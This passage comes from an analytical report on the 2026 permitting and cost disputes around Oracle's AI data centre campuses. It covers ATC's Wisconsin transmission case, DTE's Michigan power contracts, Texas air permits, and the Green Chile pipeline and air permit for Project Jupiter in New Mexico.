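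ATC then kept changing the routes and added temporary bypass lines to prevent outages during construction. Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported that a commission official testified he could not recall a comparable case with so many revisions. On July 1, 2026, an administrative law judge raised serious concerns about missing and changing information. The commission voted unanimously on August 6 to revoke its finding that the application was complete, which closed the case and canceled two public hearings planned for later that month. The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* (2026) states that the commission did not deny the project. The final order followed on September 10.

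ATC called its revisions routine, and its lawyers pointed to a solar farm the commission had approved despite a late redesign that moved a substation. Commissioner Kristi Nieto answered that at some point the commission has to ask whether it is still reviewing the same project. The chair, Summer Strand, blamed "unrealistic and unreasonable speed-to-power expectations". She also acknowledged the effect on construction timelines and in-service dates, according to Urban Milwaukee.

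ATC had filed again by September 15 (Kiefer, 2026, *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*), under the new case number 137-CE-229 (ATC, *Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project*). The project's estimated cost rose from $1.39–1.67 billion to $2.48–2.72 billion (Schulz, 2026, *Reworked Port Washington Transmission Line Could Be Wisconsin’s Costliest Ever*). About $1.1 billion, roughly the size of the increase, is for equipment to keep the grid stable as Oracle's demand fluctuates.

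If the new application takes as long as the old one to be declared complete, the 180 days will run until about June 2027. A full extension would take the decision to December 2027, the month in which ATC had planned to supply the campus. The Register published estimates from the research firm Aterio in October, and ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, gives these dates:

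| Aterio's scenario | Partial power | Full power |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| More realistic | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Slow state review | June 2028 | April 2029 |

*Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the first delivery of power at 310 megawatts in late 2027. Even if power arrives in December 2027, Oracle will have little time to test its equipment before customers expect to use it.

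The July order did not prevent this delay. The deadline comes from a Wisconsin statute, and the commission's statement cites only state law. ATC has asked for federal help with other projects as part of a group of utilities that wants FERC to suspend competitive bidding for regional lines that serve data centers. The group argues that red tape endangers national security. If FERC agreed, ATC would still need a state certificate for the Port Washington lines.

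### Who guarantees the cost in Wisconsin

FERC does have authority over who pays for the lines. ATC says in its application that Oracle will fund the $1.1 billion stabilizing system and that other customers will pay nothing for it. But Tom Content, who heads the Citizens Utility Board, a ratepayer group, told Schulz that federal regulators will decide whether this happens, because they set transmission rates.

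The state commission has tried to protect other customers in the meantime. In May 2026, it ordered data centers served by the local utility, We Energies, to pay a minimum transmission charge based on their projected use. Nieto called this a "temporary stopgap measure". The commission also tightened the financial guarantees required of data center customers, exempting those with a credit rating of at least A-/A3. Oracle said in an affidavit that it would have to post a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if Oracle does not) for more than $7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Oracle says one AI data centre could cost it a $7bn power*. The annual cost could exceed $100 million.

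On June 19, Oracle asked a court in Ozaukee County to strike down part of the order (Zenkin, 2026, *Oracle vs. the Wisconsin PSC*). The company has promised to pay all energy costs at its new AI data centers (Pitcock, 2026, *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*). The Wisconsin dispute is over how much security should back such a promise.

### Saline Township's power contracts and wetlands

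In Michigan, the utility DTE Electric asked the state's Public Service Commission to quickly approve its contracts to supply 1.4 gigawatts to the Saline Township campus. State policy allows an *ex parte* decision, without a contested case, if a contract will not raise other customers' rates. In a contested case, opponents can demand evidence and question the utility's witnesses. The commission approved the contracts with conditions on December 18, 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan regulators approve Saline Twp data center request with conditions* (2025).

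The commission voted unanimously to approve DTE's contracts to power the Michigan data center. Its chair, Dan Scripps, said the contracts showed "a net financial benefit to DTE's other customers" (Bloomberg Government's *Oracle, OpenAI Approved to Power Michigan Data Center*, 2025). Oracle said the approval protected customers from rate increases (Energy Connects' *Oracle and OpenAI Win Michigan Approval to Power New Data Center*). Some residents were furious at the shortened procedure (Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate data center gets approval to receive 1.4 gigawatts of power*). They could speak at the hearing but could not test the figures behind the claimed benefit.

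In February 2026, Attorney General Dana Nessel asked the commission to reconsider. She argued that DTE had not done enough to protect its customers and called DTE, Oracle and OpenAI "untrustworthy partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan AG Urges Revisit on Oracle Data Center Power Plan* (2026). Her objection is strongest on procedure. The contracts may well benefit other customers, but the commission can skip a contested case only if they don't raise rates, which is the question a contested case would examine.

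Michigan also largely regulates its own wetlands. Since 1984, the state has run the federal wetlands permit program in most inland waters, while the Army Corps has kept responsibility for the Great Lakes and other navigable waters. A developer filling wetlands in an inland township such as Saline would therefore normally seek a permit from the state, and the Corps' nationwide permits would not apply. A state wetlands permit does not trigger NEPA either. The July order's measures on nationwide permits and NEPA would thus have had little effect, and the decision on the power contracts was made under state policy.

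### Whether light state review is the main gap

The former regulators in Floodlight's story place the main failure with the Texas government rather than the federal government, and Hester's account supports them. Texas has no law on where power plants may be built and no state equivalent of NEPA, and TCEQ has no authority over noise and little over groundwater pumping. The air permit is therefore the main state approval for a large private power plant. TCEQ can grant even a major permit quickly, and it reportedly granted one to a 519-megawatt plant three weeks after the application.

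Enforcement may be weak too. Kathryn Guerra, a former employee of the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) who now works at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told Floodlight that the agency had resolved 39 of more than 1,400 backlogged cases in a year. TCEQ replied that it had conducted more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that its low number of enforcement actions reflected high compliance. Neither figure shows how often data centers break their permits.

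The criticism does not apply to Wisconsin, where the commission required a full environmental study and restarted a case partly because the public could no longer follow it. It applies better to Michigan's handling of the power contracts, although the Michigan commission attached conditions.

The weakness in Texas is also partly a federal matter. The EPA approves and oversees the program under which TCEQ issues air permits, and Buckheit's objection to the Abilene permits rests on federal policy. The EPA could investigate whether the developers split their project to avoid review, although its proposed construction rule suggests it is not inclined to.

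## Project Jupiter in New Mexico, 2026

Fast federal permitting has directly helped one Oracle campus, Project Jupiter in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. The campus is on private land, but most of its planned gas pipeline crosses federal land. In May 2026, the Interior Department approved that crossing after a 14-day environmental review. In August, the pipeline was still more than five months behind schedule because it also needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the state's land commissioner.

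### The gas supply

The Green Chile pipeline would run 17.77 miles from an existing pipeline to the campus and cost about $60.2 million, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Its builder, Transwestern, belongs to the Texas company Energy Transfer. The pipeline could deliver 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. That is roughly 0.4 percent of the gas produced in the lower 48 states, according to The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026).

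Wheatley gives the campus's capacity as 2.45 gigawatts, which amounts to 58.8 million kilowatt-hours a day at full use. To generate that much from the pipeline's gas, the power plant could use no more than about 6,800 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which means converting half of the gas's energy into electricity. Fuel cells can plausibly do that, but the campus would need almost all of the pipeline's capacity. Oracle plans to run the site independently of the local grid, so it has no obvious substitute if the gas is late.

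### The blanket certificate request

On January 29, 2026, Transwestern asked FERC for permission to build under its blanket certificate, a standing authorization that lets a gas pipeline company build smaller projects without a full case. The request is approved automatically if nobody protests by the deadline. Anyone, including FERC's staff, can protest for free. If a protester does not withdraw the protest within 30 days of the deadline, FERC has to consider the request itself.

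At least three protests arrived on April 13, the deadline. The Sierra Club's local chapter and two other environmental groups argued that the pipeline's route was uncertain because the New Mexico State Land Office had refused a crossing in March, and that FERC could not judge the project without knowing the exact route. They also pointed out that the blanket program has a cost limit. A detour that raised the cost by 2.5 percent, or about $1.5 million, would disqualify the pipeline, according to the Sierra Club Rio Grande Chapter's *Green Chile Pipeline Triggers Protest* (2026).

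The watchdog group Public Citizen complained that Transwestern's application did not mention the state's refusal. The group also questioned FERC's independence. A senior adviser to the White House's National Energy Dominance Council had told an energy conference in March that there would be no "federal agency or a federal regulation standing in the way" of energy projects. Public Citizen wanted FERC to publish its communications with the council.

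FERC's staff filed a narrower and more damaging protest because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would affect no historic properties. FERC's rules require the finding for a blanket project, and Transwestern had until May 13 to file it.

The staff's intervention is some evidence against Public Citizen's fear, since an agency that followed White House wishes would probably not have stopped a pipeline for an OpenAI campus over missing paperwork. The council could still influence other cases, or the commissioners' final decision in this one.

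Oracle and Transwestern asked FERC to extend the deadline. They wanted immediate approval so that Transwestern could finish the pipeline by August, according to Kiowa County Press' *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for New Mexico data center*. The opponents' lawyers replied that FERC has no procedure for such an extension.

Transwestern missed the deadline, so its request became an application for an individual certificate under section 7 of the Natural Gas Act, according to FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026). FERC's published rules required the missing document, and Transwestern had more than three months to provide it after applying. Oracle could still fairly object that one missing document, rather than any damage FERC had identified, caused months of extra review.

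### The 14-day review

While Oracle was asking FERC for more time, the Bureau of Land Management, which manages the federal land on the route for the Interior Department, finished its own review. On May 6, it announced that Interior had authorized the pipeline to cross 16 miles of public land. Transwestern would get a permanent right-of-way 50 feet wide and another 30 feet during construction, according to the bureau's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*. Such a review normally takes about a year, Kiowa County Press reports.

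The bureau attributes the speed to "emergency permitting procedures" that Interior adopted in April 2025, and its announcement does not mention the July order. The pipeline might not qualify for help under that order, because it costs far less than $500 million and adds no electric load of its own. Unless officials treated it as part of the data center, it would need a national security justification or a designation by a cabinet secretary.

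The 14-day review also helped less than the comparison with a year suggests. Transwestern could not build without FERC's approval, and FERC began preparing its own environmental assessment with the bureau's help. In July, FERC set December 3 as the deadline for other agencies' federal approvals. Without the emergency procedures, the bureau could presumably have relied on that assessment and decided by then. The fast review therefore gained about seven months on one approval, but Transwestern still could not build during that time.

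Unlike the bureau's fast-track review, FERC's assessment had a guaranteed 30-day comment period, but only because the blanket request had failed. If nobody had protested in April and the state had consented to the crossing, construction could have started without that second chance to comment.

### The state land commissioner's refusals

The route also crosses roughly a mile of state trust land, which New Mexico manages to raise money for schools and other public institutions. Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard refused permission on March 20. On July 15, she rejected Energy Transfer's request to reconsider (Schulz, 2026, *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter*).

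Garcia Richard wrote that the project would bring "no significant benefits for state lands" and would place an extreme burden on the state's water and natural resources. She also objected to its greenhouse gas emissions. Another reason was the small revenue the state would receive, according to D'Ammassa (2026) in *NM land commissioner rejects Project Jupiter pipeline request for second time*. Revenue is her office's responsibility, but her other objections concern the campus more than the strip of land, and a state environmental agency was already reviewing the campus's emissions. Garcia Richard was the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, so supporters of the project may suspect a political motive, though her two decisions were consistent.

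Transwestern could not have delivered gas in August even if she had agreed, because FERC did not plan to publish its environmental assessment until September 4. The Next Web therefore gives her too much of the responsibility for the first delay when it describes her as the one official standing in the way.

Her refusal may not be final either. A company with a FERC certificate can ask a federal court to let it take the land it needs in return for compensation, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this power extends to state land. Transwestern could instead go around the state's parcel, but it would need the bureau's permission for any added stretch on federal land.

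### The air permit and Oracle's two letters

Meanwhile, the New Mexico Environment Department was considering the power plant's emissions. The January application proposed gas turbines and diesel generators in two on-site power systems, the East and West Microgrids. In late April, the developers changed the plan to Bloom Energy fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it.

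Oracle supported both versions in letters to the state dated March 2 (Oracle, 2026) and July 2 (*New Mexico Environment Department Letter*, 2026).

| Subject | March 2 | July 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power source | Gas microgrids | Fuel cells running on natural gas |
| Expected emissions | Lower than the worst case in the application | Compared with the January plan: nitrogen oxides down 92%, particulates 83%, carbon monoxide 67%, volatile organic compounds 38%, carbon dioxide 21% |
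| Later reductions | Solar power or fuel cells by the end of 2029; funding for projects that permanently cut at least 100 tons of nitrogen oxides in the region | Hydrogen or biogas once available at the necessary scale and practical to use |
| Jobs | About 4,000 in construction and up to 1,500 afterwards | About 4,000 in construction and 1,500 afterwards |
| Energy costs | Oracle will pay all of them | Oracle will pay all of them and fully fund the energy infrastructure |

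Both letters also promise $360 million in direct payments to the county and $50 million for local water systems. Neither letter mentions the July order or the AI Action Plan, which have no bearing on a state air permit. The second does say that the campus will help keep the United States at the forefront of innovation.

The switch to fuel cells was a substantial improvement for people living nearby. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, and cutting them by 92 percent goes well beyond the original promise to fund reductions elsewhere. Oracle says the change was a response to concerns from residents and local leaders. If so, the slower state process gave them time to influence the design.

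The climate benefit is much smaller because natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, whether a turbine burns it or a fuel cell converts it. If the pipeline ran at full capacity all year, the campus would emit about 7.7 million metric tons. In its March letter, Oracle counted fuel cells among possible "carbon free" sources, but they are carbon-free only if they run on a carbon-free fuel. The July letter no longer includes the 2029 target for solar power or fuel cells and gives no date for replacing natural gas.

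Oracle's promise to pay its energy costs is also easier to keep in New Mexico than elsewhere. The campus will not draw power from the local utility, so few grid costs could end up on household bills. The promise does not cover the effect of such a large new customer on regional gas prices. The promise matters more at the Wisconsin and Michigan campuses, which will use the grid.

Permitting has been slow. Opponents took two challenges to the New Mexico Supreme Court, which rejected both in September and allowed permitting to resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). In October, Searchlight New Mexico reported another delay.

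### The missed date and the force majeure notice

On August 14, Transwestern told FERC that it expected the pipeline to enter service on February 1, 2027, instead of August 15, 2026. Oracle's shares fell about 4 percent that day. Energy Transfer is also planning more than 500 miles of pipeline to serve data centers in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to KANW (2026), so it depends much less on this one line than Project Jupiter does.

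Six weeks later, news broke that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the developer, a subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which is responsible for construction. Wheatley explains that Oracle wanted the right to delay scheduled payments if the campus did not open by its 2028 target, and was not trying to leave the project.

Oracle said at the same time that the project "remains on our planned schedule", and Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments. Both statements can be true, since a pipeline that opened in February 2027 would still be ready before 2028, and a company may send such a notice early to protect its contractual rights. But Oracle evidently thought a serious delay was likely enough to prepare for.

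Oracle also had reason to protect its cash. It spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in the quarter before the notice, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and its free cash flow was negative $5 billion. Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said that Oracle had a weaker cash position than its large competitors and that such delays would affect it more. He added that investors were worried Oracle might have to wait longer to record revenue from contracts it had already signed.

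### The attorney general's objection

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged FERC's environmental assessment on October 5. He argued that FERC had studied the pipeline but not the effects of the data center it would supply (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). Torrez compared this to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring the exhaust. He also argued that the likely effects were significant enough to require a full environmental impact statement.

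Torrez has a strong case on the facts. The pipeline has no other announced customer, and the campus cannot run as planned without it. The campus would also produce far more emissions than building 18 miles of pipe.

The law is less favorable to Torrez. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, the Supreme Court held that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of separate projects that its own decision might make possible. It also told courts to defer to agencies on the scope of their reviews. FERC regulates the pipeline but not the data center, so Torrez would have to persuade a court that the two are one project. His best argument is that each depends on the other.

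If FERC's view prevails, no federal review will cover the whole campus, since the Bureau of Land Management examined a strip of desert and FERC examined a pipeline. The state's air permit would be the main environmental review of the power plant, as it is at Abilene. New Mexico's process has given opponents far more opportunity to intervene than Texas gave the people living beside Abilene's turbines.

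### FERC's plans for wider blanket approvals

FERC has meanwhile been trying to let more gas projects avoid a full case. In September, FERC chairman Laura Swett argued that projects without major effects on pipeline operations or customers should not face unnecessary scrutiny, according to Law360's *FERC Chair Maintains Push To Fast-Track Gas Pipeline Work*.

On October 15, FERC proposed blanket authorizations for certain changes at liquefied natural gas plants, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Natural Gas*. Swett said that the supply of American gas was limited only by the difficulty of getting it to market, according to Howland's (2026) *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*.

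Green Chile doesn't fully support either side of this debate. A higher cost limit would have addressed the environmental groups' point about a detour, but the historic preservation finding would still have been missing. A protest also doesn't always defeat a blanket request. In June, FERC denied a protest and authorized a Cheniere pipeline under its blanket certificate, according to FERC's *Summaries June 2026 Commission Meeting* (2026). Transwestern might therefore have stayed on the fast route if it had filed the preservation finding on time.

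### The position in December 2026

It is uncertain whether FERC has approved the pipeline. On November 19, FERC unanimously approved a group of major gas projects. *Cheniere Gets Federal Approval for Major Sabine Pass LNG Expansion* (Reuters via MarineLink, 2026) covers that day's decisions and names Cheniere's export plant and related pipelines, but not Green Chile. The December 3 deadline has passed, but it applied to other agencies and did not require FERC to rule.

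The February date looks difficult unless approval comes by the end of November. Transwestern's original schedule left about four months between the end of the protest period and the start of service, and in May Oracle still hoped to have the pipeline built in three months. Three to four months from December 3 would put the first gas in March or April 2027. Litigation over the state land could delay it further.

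As of the latest reports, from October, the air permit was also not final. Even if Transwestern completes the pipeline, the developer needs that permit to run the fuel cells.
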